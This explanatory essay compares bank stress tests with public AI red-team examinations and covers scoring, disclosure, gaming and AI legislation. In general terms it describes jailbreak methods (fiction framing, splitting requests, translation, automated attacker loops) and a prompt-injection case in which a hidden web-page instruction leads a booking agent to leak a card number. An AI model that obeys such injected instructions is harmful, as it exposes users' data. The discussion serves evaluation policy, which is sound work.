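# Lessons from published bank stress tests for public AI red-team examinations

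## How bank stress tests and AI red-team examinations work

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. A supervisor, usually a central bank, sets a scenario, which is a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. It then works out what each bank would earn and lose in that scenario and how much capital would remain. US supervisors have published results for individual banks since 2009, and European supervisors have done so since 2010. A red-team examination of an AI system is a structured test in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully or get past its safeguards, then report the results. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy.

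In both cases, outsiders rely on a figure to judge something they cannot inspect themselves, such as the quality of a loan book or the reliability of a chatbot's refusals. Bank supervisors have argued with banks and with each other for seventeen years about how to produce such figures, while governments have only recently begun to ask for them for AI systems.

### From a recession on paper to a capital ratio

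A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The most important figure in a stress test is the common equity tier 1 ratio, called "the capital ratio" here. It is a bank's loss-absorbing common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a dollar of business lending counts for more than a dollar of government bonds. A bank with $12 billion of this equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

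The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs the country's stress test. Its 2025 rule proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, describes how the test works. The test starts with a "severely adverse" scenario of 28 published variables, some American and some foreign. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell 30% and commercial property prices fell 39%, according to the Fed's announcement as reprinted by Markets Media. The Fed also tests banks with large trading desks against a sudden repricing of financial markets and the failure of the trading partner whose default would cost them most.

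Each bank then files detailed reports on its loans and securities, and the Fed checks them and sends back what looks wrong. If a portfolio's data remain too poor to use, the Fed assigns it a high loss rate, for example one at the 90th percentile of the rates it has projected for other banks. Poor data therefore tend to raise a bank's projected losses more than accurate data showing weak assets would.

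The scenario and the data then go into the supervisory model, which is really twenty-one component models whose outputs the Fed adds up. For most types of loan the core is one multiplication:

projected loss in a quarter = probability of default × share of the loan lost on default × amount outstanding at default

If 2% of a $10 million pool of loans defaults in a quarter and the bank recovers 60 cents on the dollar, the loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $80,000. A recession raises the first two terms, because higher unemployment increases defaults and lower house prices mean that a repossessed house covers less of the debt. The Fed repeats the calculation for nine quarters, subtracts the losses and running costs from projected revenue, adjusts for tax, and calculates a capital ratio for each quarter. It also assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size. Otherwise a bank could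 appear healthy by ceasing to lend, which the supervisor wants to prevent in a real recession.

The Fed wants projections that are independent of the banks' own and comparable across banks, so its model leaves out many details specific to each bank, including its strategic plans. As a result, the projections are somewhat less accurate for any one bank.

The Federal Reserve publishes the results by the end of June. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* covers the 2026 test of 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio started at 12.8%, fell to a low of 11.2% and recovered to 12.7% by the ninth quarter. In the scenario, the banks lost $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans, but earned $719 billion in revenue net of running costs, so they roughly broke even before tax over the full period. The ratio dipped largely because the Fed books the losses from the market shock in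 the first quarter and makes banks set money aside for loan losses a year ahead, while revenue arrives a quarter at a time.

Results varied widely among individual banks. First Citizens' capital ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7%, while Charles Schwab's never dropped below its starting point. Projected loan losses ranged from 0.7% of balances at Schwab to 20.7% at Synchrony, a big credit-card lender. Most of that spread comes from the types of loans the banks make. The Fed projected losses of 17.1% on credit cards and 1.5% on ordinary US mortgages.

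European supervisors rely more on banks' own projections than the Fed does. In the exercise that the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates for the European Union, every bank runs the same three-year scenario through its own models, following a long common rulebook. Supervisors then compare the submissions with one another and with their own estimates, and send back figures that look too optimistic. The Bank of England also collects projections from the banks and combines them with its own models and judgement. A bank knows its own loans better than any supervisor does, but it has an obvious interest in a favourable result. The largest US banks also run their own tests on the Fed's scenarios, but only the Fed's figures go into their capital requirements.

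### From a falling ratio to a capital requirement

Since 2020 the US result has fed straight into a rule about how much capital a bank must hold. The link is the stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve calculates from the fall in the ratio and the bank's dividend plans:

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%

Dividends, like the rest of the sum, are measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.2% at its lowest point, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.4%. The 2.8-point fall plus the dividends comes to 3.2%, which is above the floor, so the buffer is 3.2%. Every large bank must also meet a flat minimum of 4.5%, so this one needs 7.7% in all and has 4.3 points to spare. If its ratio fell below 7.7%, limits on dividends and share buybacks would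 start to apply.

A bank's buffer depends on how far its capital ratio falls in the test, not on the lowest level the ratio reaches. UBS Americas had a projected low of 15.3% in the 2026 test, higher than nearly every other bank's, yet the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists it with a buffer of 5.2%, set from an earlier test. Goldman Sachs has a buffer of 3.4%. Adding the flat minimum of 4.5% and a surcharge of 3.5% for its importance to the world financial system brings its total requirement to 11.4%.

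Because the buffer has a floor of 2.5%, a bank with dividends of 0.4% gets the same buffer whether its ratio falls by half a point or by two points. Wells Fargo, PNC, Truist and many other banks are at this floor. A somewhat better result would change their figures in the published table but not their requirement.

The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027. Later in the year, it adopted a rule that will average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

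### How the bank tests began

The first US test was an emergency measure. In early 2009 investors could not tell which large banks were sound, and assumed the worst about all of them. The Treasury and the Fed put 19 institutions through a common scenario and told 10 of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Nine raised the money privately within the six months allowed. This account comes from *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a Fed governor who was at the Treasury at the time. He attributes much of the test's success to the public money backing it. An examiner is in a much stronger position to announce that a bank is short of capital if someone has already promised to supply it.

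The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the emergency stress test a regular one, and in 2011 the Fed began reviewing banks' capital plans every year. In 2009 supervisors had relied on the banks' own data and modelling assumptions, which they reviewed and challenged, but the Fed now projected most losses with its own models. It could also block a bank's dividends if the bank's results were poor or the Fed thought it planned badly. The 2020 buffer replaced that veto with the calculation described above, and the Fed moved its assessment of banks' planning into ordinary supervision.

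In Europe, a committee of national supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks in 2010. The EBA took over in 2011 and now runs a test every two years. The Bank of England began testing in 2014 with eight large British lenders and has since also moved to a test every two years.

### From a threat to an attack success rate

A red-team examination begins with a description of who the attacker is, what access the attacker has, and what would count as harm. The description has to be specific enough to test, such as "a person with no scientific training, using only the public chat window, obtains workable instructions for making a nerve agent" rather than "misuse of the chatbot." Another testable threat is a newer type that security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page so that an AI agent, reading the page while booking a flight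 for someone, hands over that person's card number. Like the scenario in a bank stress test, the threat description determines what the test can and cannot find.

Testers then try to get a forbidden request past the system. They may present it as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts, translate it, or keep pressing it over a long conversation. Programs can do this at scale. One AI model writes an attack, the target responds, a second model grades the response, and the first uses the grade to write a better attack.

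Scoring responses is difficult. A system may agree to explain how to make a poison and then give instructions that would not produce one. A lenient examiner would count this as safe and a strict one as a breach, so the choice of scoring rules can greatly change the headline figure. Experts can grade a few hundred responses by hand. For tens of thousands, examiners mostly use another language model with a written rubric and check a sample of its grades themselves.

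A red-team report usually describes the worst cases and gives an attack success rate for each kind of harm, which is the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour. Testers often leave the attacks that worked out of the report, at least until the developer has had time to respond.

Thirty successes in a thousand attempts is a success rate of 3%, but attackers do not stop after one try. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, someone who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some attacks are hopeless from the start, but an attacker who keeps trying is still much more likely to succeed than the rate per attempt suggests. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan held an open competition to break 22 AI agents, with the UK's AI Security Institute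 among its backers. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded a little over 60,000 times, a rate of roughly 3.4%. The organisers also found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries, so a press release could truthfully report either result about the same agents.

The Fed can test 32 banks against the same recession, but a red team's success rate depends on both the AI system and the attackers. A low rate may mean that the system is robust, or that the testers were tired, inexperienced or hurried. An examiner can make comparisons fair by running the same fixed set of attacks against every system, but the test then leaves out attackers who adapt, and they are the main reason for red-teaming.

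### Who does the attacking

The developer's own staff know the system best and can test it months before release, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. Contractors bring skills the developer lacks, such as expertise in virology or fluency in a language none of its engineers speak, but the developer still picks them, pays them and usually decides what they may publish. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and have no product to sell, though so far they have depended heavily on the access that developers grant them. Members of the public try a wider variety of attacks than any small team can, but their effort is uneven. Other AI systems can run repeatable tests cheaply and without breaks, but they have blind spots, so an examiner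 who uses the same attacking model for every test will keep missing the same problems.

AI red-team examinations can follow either the American or the European way of testing banks. An outside body can attack the AI system, as the Fed tests banks with its own models, or the developer can test the system under common rules while outsiders check and challenge the work, as in the EBA's exercise. Much of what AI companies now publish about their own red-teaming resembles the European approach, but without common rules and often without outsiders challenging the work.

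The best-known public red-team event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Volunteers and non-profit groups organised it with encouragement from the White House, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied language models. About 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to try challenges from a list of 21, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit-card number, make a false claim about a political event or get a sum wrong. One student got a model to state that 9 + 10 = 21, at first by telling it that the answer was an inside joke.

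The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, which the organisers later analysed and released as a data set, and it gave many people their first chance to attack a model. The organisers did not rank the models or say which company's model had produced which results, presumably in part because this helped persuade eight competitors to take part. A ranking would have meant little anyway, because players chose their own challenges and competed for points, so the success rates depend partly on where people thought the easy points were.

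A smaller exercise in October 2024 had more official backing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Over two days in Arlington, Virginia, a few dozen people who had passed a qualifying round attacked several AI products and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had written up the results but never released them.

### Four things "public" can mean

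The Arlington exercise was public in some ways but not others. A public body supported it and members of the public took part, but the public learned the results only through a magazine. People who call for public testing of AI often mean just one of four separate things: a public body runs the test, the public can take part in it, the examiner publishes the results, or the examiner publishes the test materials. The materials are the scenarios and models in a bank test, and the attack sets and scoring rules in an AI test. Result disclosure means publishing how each bank or AI system did, and test disclosure means publishing the materials.

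| Examination | Public body runs it? | Public takes part? | Results out? | Test materials out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed stress test, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, for each bank | Scenario in full, models in outline |
| Fed stress test, 2026 | Yes | Only by commenting on the scenario and models | Yes, for each bank | Scenario, equations and coefficients |
| DEF CON, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, with no company's name attached | Challenges and, later, the conversations |
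| Typical pre-release test by a government institute | Yes | No | Sometimes, often as a summary | Rarely |

Almost all the difference between the Fed's two rows is in the last column. In its 2023 description of its methods, the Federal Reserve wrote that the models "continue to not be published in full", and that withholding them helped keep the test effective. By the end of 2025 it had published the equations and coefficients on its website, while how much it disclosed about results had hardly changed.

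The Federal Reserve releases the final scenario only after the date of its snapshot of the banks' portfolios, so banks can study the scenario but can no longer rearrange their loans to suit that year's test. An AI examiner could do much the same by publishing the attack set only after testing, though the developer could still train its next model on those attacks.

### Gaming and teaching to the test

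Gaming means raising the score without making the bank or the AI system safer. The Fed worries that if it released the scenario early, banks would "reduce measured losses without reducing the actual riskiness of the portfolios". Teaching to the test means making real improvements, but only on what the test measures.

In the late 2010s, according to Barr, some banks gamed the stress tests by buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and for some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them and the price would have become prohibitive as an actual downturn approached. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

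As an example of teaching to the test, suppose a bank sees that the Fed projects loss rates of 17.1% on credit cards and 1.5% on mortgages, and moves much of its lending from cards to mortgages. Its losses in a recession really would be lower. But it would be more exposed to rising interest rates, which reduce the value of long-term fixed-rate mortgages. The Fed's usual recession scenario doesn't cover that risk, because interest rates fall in it.

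In an AI examination, a developer who gets hold of the examiner's prompts and adds a filter that blocks those exact wordings is gaming the test. The prompts' success rate might drop from 20% to 1%, then return to 20% once somebody rephrases them. A developer who trains a model until it refuses weapons questions however people phrase them has made a real improvement. But if the examination covers only conversations, the same model may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page when it works as an agent, and the developer has had no reason to check for that.

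Rewording the attacks while testing for the same danger will therefore expose the filter, but the gap in the agent's defences shows up only when someone tests for a different danger. The two problems need different remedies, because keeping the test items secret makes gaming harder but doesn't address a category of harm that the examiner left out.

In practice, gaming can be hard to distinguish from honest improvement. The macro hedges count as gaming only because they would have failed when the banks needed them. If a bank had bought protection that lasted through a recession, at a price it could keep paying, the same entry in its stress test would have been an honest but narrow improvement. Supervisors had to read the contracts to tell the difference, because the projected capital ratio would have been the same in both cases.

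## What AI examinations are proposed, and how far banks are a fair comparison

None of the main AI laws and bills in Europe, the United States or Britain would copy the Fed's arrangement, in which a public body runs one test on every large firm and publishes each firm's result. The laws already passed mostly leave testing to the developer. The American bills that would introduce an outside examiner have stalled in committee. The US government does examine some models before release, but it does not publish the terms.

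### Europe: a duty to attack your own model

The European Union comes closest to making red-teaming compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Companies can do this in-house, since Recital 114, an explanatory note to the Act, allows "internal or independent external testing". Article 55 mentions standardised protocols but does not supply a common set of attacks, so two companies can comply and produce results that cannot be compared.

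Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to examine these models. It can demand information and access, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission's AI Office writes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. Formal examinations will probably be exceptions, whereas the bank tests follow a regular schedule.

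The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such an examination. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make it work), its source code, and any access the company's employees have. It can also order the company to switch off logs that would record what the examiner does.

Bank supervisors have never needed a rule like that last one, because a bank sends its data to the Fed and doesn't watch the calculation. An AI examiner's prompts normally pass through the developer's own computers. If logging is on, using a hidden test set even once would reveal it to the developer. Examiners keep these test items from developers so that they cannot tune their systems to them.

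The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, after checking at least the previous twelve months for contracts with the company or its competitors. Those experts must keep what they learn confidential. The regulation's chapter on evaluations contains no duty to publish the findings and sets no attack success rate at which a model fails. Fines are for breaches of the Act, and the company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

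### The American states: publish your own account

California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires less testing and more publishing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish a report before they deploy a frontier model, the law's term for the most advanced models. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of "any third-party evaluators", though developers don't have to use any. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, which they can redact to protect trade secrets or security. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

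*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments, and that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system has no duty under the law to reduce it. Although the group is campaigning for stricter rules, its second objection is serious for anyone hoping to learn from bank stress tests, because a US bank that does badly in one has to hold more capital whether or not it agrees with the result.

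New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template as California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois joined them in July 2026. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

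The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If the framework promises that three people will spend two days red-teaming, the company passes once they have done so. Under an equivalent rule for banks, an auditor would check whether each bank had run the stress test it chose for itself.

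CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law.

### Bills that would bring in an outside examiner

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an examination much more like the Fed's test. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test every AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department's red teams would need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

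The bill attaches no penalty to a poor result, so a developer that cooperates fully but does very badly would receive a formal report on the risks and could then deploy. The tests would be classified, so the public would learn little, although the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day the senators introduced it.

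A House bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act*, would use private examiners with government licences. It covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have:

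- 14 days to tell the verifier what it is doing about the recommendations, after which the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough
- 30 days to publish the report, with redactions that officials can challenge.

The verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so red-teaming would be compulsory only if Commerce insisted on it. Under the bill, developers would have to respond to recommendations but would not have to follow them, though Commerce could write stricter rules. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

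According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, this bill followed a June draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the states would have licensed the verifiers. The draft also included a three-year clause restricting state law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A federal law with a similar clause might stop the Illinois audits before they start. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

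### A voluntary American framework and a British proposal

The US government already examines some models under a voluntary framework that originated in a June 2026 White House executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places the order in a week of competing federal proposals. IAPP read it as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least where national security is at stake.

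The government has not published the framework's terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the testers try or what counts as a bad result. In comments on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI argued that the country needs a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate" way to handle the national security risks of the most advanced systems, but advised against passing the draft as written.

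In Britain, Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's "champion" for AI in financial services, proposed that one body should test the general-purpose models that banks use. The Global Treasurer reported that the Bank of England and the government were considering the idea, and that the AI Security Institute was most likely to do the testing. About three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI, and each bank has to do its own checks on the same few models, most of them American. A shared test would avoid this duplication. It is still only a proposal, and the published outline does not specify whether anyone outside the banks would see the results.

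Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has suggested adding AI-driven scenarios to future market-wide stress tests, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. That would test how the financial system copes when AI programs misbehave, whereas Rees wants to test the AI models themselves.

| Law or proposal | Who tests | Is red-teaming compulsory? | What the public sees | After a poor result |
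|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Yes | No general duty to publish results | Orders to reduce the risk, recall; fines for breaches |
| California SB 53, enacted | Developer | No | Framework and summaries of assessments | No duty to reduce the risk |
| New York RAISE Act, enacted | Developer | No | Much as in California | Much as in California |
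| Illinois SB 315, in force from 2027 | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | No | Much as in California | Fines for breaking the law, not for the result |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, in committee | Department of Energy | Yes | Little, because the tests are classified | A report to the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, in committee | Licensed private verifier | Depends on the licence | Redacted report | Recommendations; suspension if danger is imminent |
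| US voluntary framework, operating | Federal government | Terms withheld | Terms withheld | Terms withheld |
| UK central testing, proposed | Probably the AI Security Institute | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### What others have taken from the banks

Microsoft brought together experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy, to ask what their ways of testing could teach AI evaluators. The law professor Kathryn Judge wrote the study of bank stress tests in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. She ranks the tests among the most important regulatory innovations from the 2008 crisis, but argues that their benefits depend on the conditions in which supervisors run them. In 2009 supervisors could base the scenario on a crisis already under way, and they had public money available. In a calm year they have to guess which recession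 to prepare for. People who choose the threats for an AI examination have to make much the same kind of guess.

Judge also sees value in the tests that banks run on themselves, because these show how well a bank manages risk. An AI examiner could similarly ask for the developer's own red-team findings before starting, then compare them with what the examiner finds. If outsiders found in a week what the developer had missed in six months, that would be useful to know whatever the attack success rate.

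Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity. It suggests that testing in these fields may serve more to produce useful information about risk than to trigger enforcement, while aviation and medicines rely on strict tests before release. This description fits the American bank test poorly, because that test has fed directly into capital requirements since 2020. It fits the British and European tests better. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in which approach to testing governments copy. The report acknowledges that no analogy fits AI perfectly and warns that early design choices are hard to undo.

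Another reading of the bank record is that central banks got useful results because they varied the scenario and kept their models secret, which largely prevented banks from gaming the tests. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, advised on the design of mortgage securities before 2008 and then rated those same securities, and the issuers paid them. An AI developer who knew the test in advance, or who paid the tester, could get a good score in the same way. People who argue this also stress that the Fed is more independent of politicians than most regulators are.

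The warning about who pays applies directly to the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would hire their own verifiers. The case for secrecy has weakened. The Fed has now published its equations and coefficients, so its current practice no longer supports the claim that central banks keep their models secret. The macro hedges that Barr described also show that banks could game a test without ever seeing its model, because they only had to guess that the next scenario would look like the last one.

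### Matching the parts

| Bank stress test | AI red-team examination | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Threat: who attacks, with what access, to cause what harm | Well; each limits what the test can find |
| Data on the bank's loans and securities | Access to the model | Partly; the developer may be able to watch the test |
| Supervisory model | Attack set and scoring rule | Partly; there is far less history to check them against |
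| Capital ratio | Safety score, such as an attack success rate | Poorly |
| Required ratio | Highest score at which a developer may release | No agreed equivalent |

The supervisory model deserves a closer look, because an attack set does only part of its job. Decades of loan records help the Fed to estimate every term in its loss formula. A similar formula for an AI system would be:

expected harm = number of real attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success

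A red team measures only the share of attempts that succeed, and only for its own attackers. If people made a million attempts a year to misuse a system and 3% worked, there would be 30,000 successes, but the harm would depend on whether they produced rude poems or convincing fraud letters. The examiner has to get the number of attempts and the harm from each success from other sources, such as police reports or the developer's records of misuse, and for the worst harms there are almost no cases to count.

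### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank stress test measures losses in dollars. A dollar lost on credit cards reduces a bank's capital as much as a dollar lost on mortgages, so the Fed can add the two, and a dollar of new capital makes up for either. AI has no common unit of resilience. Suppose an examiner makes 100 attempts to get a phishing email and 100 to get instructions for a nerve agent. System A writes ten phishing emails and refuses every request about nerve agents. System B complies with one request of each kind. Most people would much rather have A on the market, even though its overall attack success rate is 5% and B's is 1%.

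The examiner could weight each harm, much as capital rules weight a bank's assets by risk. Bank risk weights also involve judgement, but regulators can check them against a long record of losses. The FRONTIER Act shows how hard such judgements are without that record. It defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Two honest verifiers could reach results for the same model that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the developer would choose which of them to hire.

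Attackers, unlike recessions, also respond to published test results. House prices don't change because of what the Fed publishes about Synchrony's credit cards, but an attacker who reads that a chatbot complies with harmful requests in Zulu will write to it in Zulu. Publishing results therefore creates a risk in AI that it doesn't create in banking, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. Disclosure can still cause harm in banking, because depositors and investors react to bad news about a bank, and Judge notes that supervisors hesitate to reveal it unless they can contain the fallout. But attackers, unlike depositors, invent new threats to test for, so a low success rate against last year's attack set may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

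The tested system may also no longer exist by the time the report comes out. The Fed works from a snapshot of a bank's portfolios and can rely on the result for a year or more, because a big loan book changes slowly. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to a customer's email in an afternoon. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" would require a new public report, though somebody would still have to decide which changes are substantial. A verifier who decided that an earlier finding no longer held would have seven days to say so. An examiner can rerun a fixed set of attacks automatically after every update, but can't repeat a test that needs forty virologists that often.

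The comparison with banks breaks down almost entirely once a developer releases a model's weights. A bank that does badly is still a single institution, and its supervisor can stop it paying dividends while it recovers. Anyone can copy published weights, retrain them to remove the refusals, and run the result on their own machines. The Commission can order a recall, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover modified versions of a model as well as the original, but neither can delete the copies people have already downloaded. The examiner therefore has to finish before the weights are released, and has to try removing the safeguards, because people who download the model will try to do the same.

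## Deciding whether to publish results: what investors learned about banks

An examiner who has finished a test can give the result to the firm alone or publish it under the firm's name. The case for publishing a bank's result depends on investors learning something new about the bank, then changing what they will pay for its shares and what they charge to lend to it. A weak bank's managers then have a reason to raise capital or take less risk, because a low share price makes new capital expensive and puts their jobs in danger. Economists call this market discipline. Supervisors may benefit too, since they can watch a share price every day but can inspect a loan book only occasionally.

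None of this happens if investors already know what the results will be. Most studies therefore test whether prices move when the results are published. These studies cannot show whether the banks later became safer, which has to be judged from other evidence.

### How to tell whether investors learned anything

The usual method is the event study. A researcher first measures how a bank's shares normally move with the market, using months of ordinary trading, and then calculates how far they departed from that pattern when the news arrived:

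abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose a bank's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on results day and the shares rise 4.2%, the extra 3% is the abnormal return. Researchers normally add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaks early or investors take time to react.

Averaging these returns across banks can hide the effect. If one bank's shares rise by an abnormal 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, although investors have changed their minds about both. Averaging the sizes of the moves and ignoring their signs gives 3%. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, argue that this problem helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the tests gave investors new information. Because share prices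 move every day, an average that ignores signs is above zero even without news, so researchers compare it with its usual level for the same banks.

A bank's shares can rise after a poor result if investors had feared worse, as happened in 2009.

### The 2009 test

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied 18 of the 19 banks in the first American stress test, leaving out GMAC because it had no publicly traded shares. Nine of the 18 turned out to need more capital. The researchers measured average abnormal returns over three trading days for each of four moments when investors might have learned something.

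| Event in 2009 | Banks that needed capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the test, 10 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Government explains how it will use the results, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Supervisors publish their method, 24 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Supervisors publish the results, 7 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

Bank shares moved most ten weeks before the stress test results were published. In late February the Treasury set out its terms for supplying capital, and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks that later proved short of capital jumped, while shares in the other banks barely moved. Investors had evidently worked out for themselves which banks were weak.

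The price of insuring against a bank's default through contracts called credit default swaps also moved. This price, or spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. In late February, spreads on the weaker banks fell by 29 to 45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the stronger ones. The terms of the Treasury's capital mattered mainly to shareholders, so Peristiani and colleagues conclude that Bernanke's remarks caused at least part of the fall.

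In May the weaker banks' shares rose again, although supervisors had just announced that these banks needed $75 billion. Analysts had expected $100 billion to $200 billion. The researchers used each bank's share-price jump in February to estimate the shortfall investors already expected. After adjusting for those expectations, they found that banks with larger shortfalls did worse in May, which showed that investors had known which banks were short of capital but not by how much.

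This result comes from 18 banks and depends on the February jump being a good proxy for expectations. The choice of "normal" months also matters a great deal. Peristiani and colleagues used months before the crisis, when bank shares were much calmer. Flannery and colleagues tried two other periods. The average movement in May 2009, up or down, was 9.5%. This was not significantly different, statistically, from the 6.5% average over three ordinary days in the turbulent months before the release, but it was clearly larger than the usual 2.7% in the calmer months afterwards.

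The February finding is useful to an AI examiner even if the May finding is less certain. Investors reacted most strongly when they learned what the government would do about a bad result. If an examiner publishes an attack success rate without explaining what will happen as a result, readers have to guess at the consequences, which may matter more to them than the rate.

### Annual tests in calmer years

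Flannery and colleagues studied nine releases of stress test results from 2009 to 2015, comparing 17 to 23 tested banks with 39 to 53 large banks that the Fed did not test. Excluding 2009, tested banks' shares moved an average of 2.0% up or down around a release, compared with 1.3% over an ordinary three-day period. The movement was larger than usual on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. When gains and losses were allowed to offset each other, the average ranged from −2.2% in 2011 to +4.3% in 2012, so averaging across the years would have hidden much of the reaction.

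The release of stress test results moved the share prices of riskier and more indebted banks most. It also moved the share prices of untested banks, particularly those that usually followed the prices of tested banks. Investors seem to have treated the results partly as news about banking in general.

Share prices alone cannot show why investors reacted to a stress test. During these years a poor result could lead the Fed to block a bank's dividends, so shareholders had reason to care about the test even if they thought it was no guide to the bank's strength. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) separates news about a bank's strength from news about its dividends. From 2013 to 2019 the Fed released its results in two stages, about a week apart. The first set showed how each bank fared in the hypothetical recession if it kept paying dividends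 at the previous year's level, and carried no direct consequences. The second set used the bank's new dividend plans, which the Fed could then reject.

The researchers compared banks' share prices with their default-swap spreads, the cost of insuring their debt. News about dividends matters mainly to shareholders, but news that a bank is less likely to fail should raise its share price and lower its spread. In the first stage, when a bank's lowest projected capital ratio was one percentage point higher than in the previous year's test, its shares rose about 0.2% overnight and its spread fell by about 0.4 basis points. In the second stage, a rejected dividend plan cut the share price by about 2.1%, with no detectable change in the spread.

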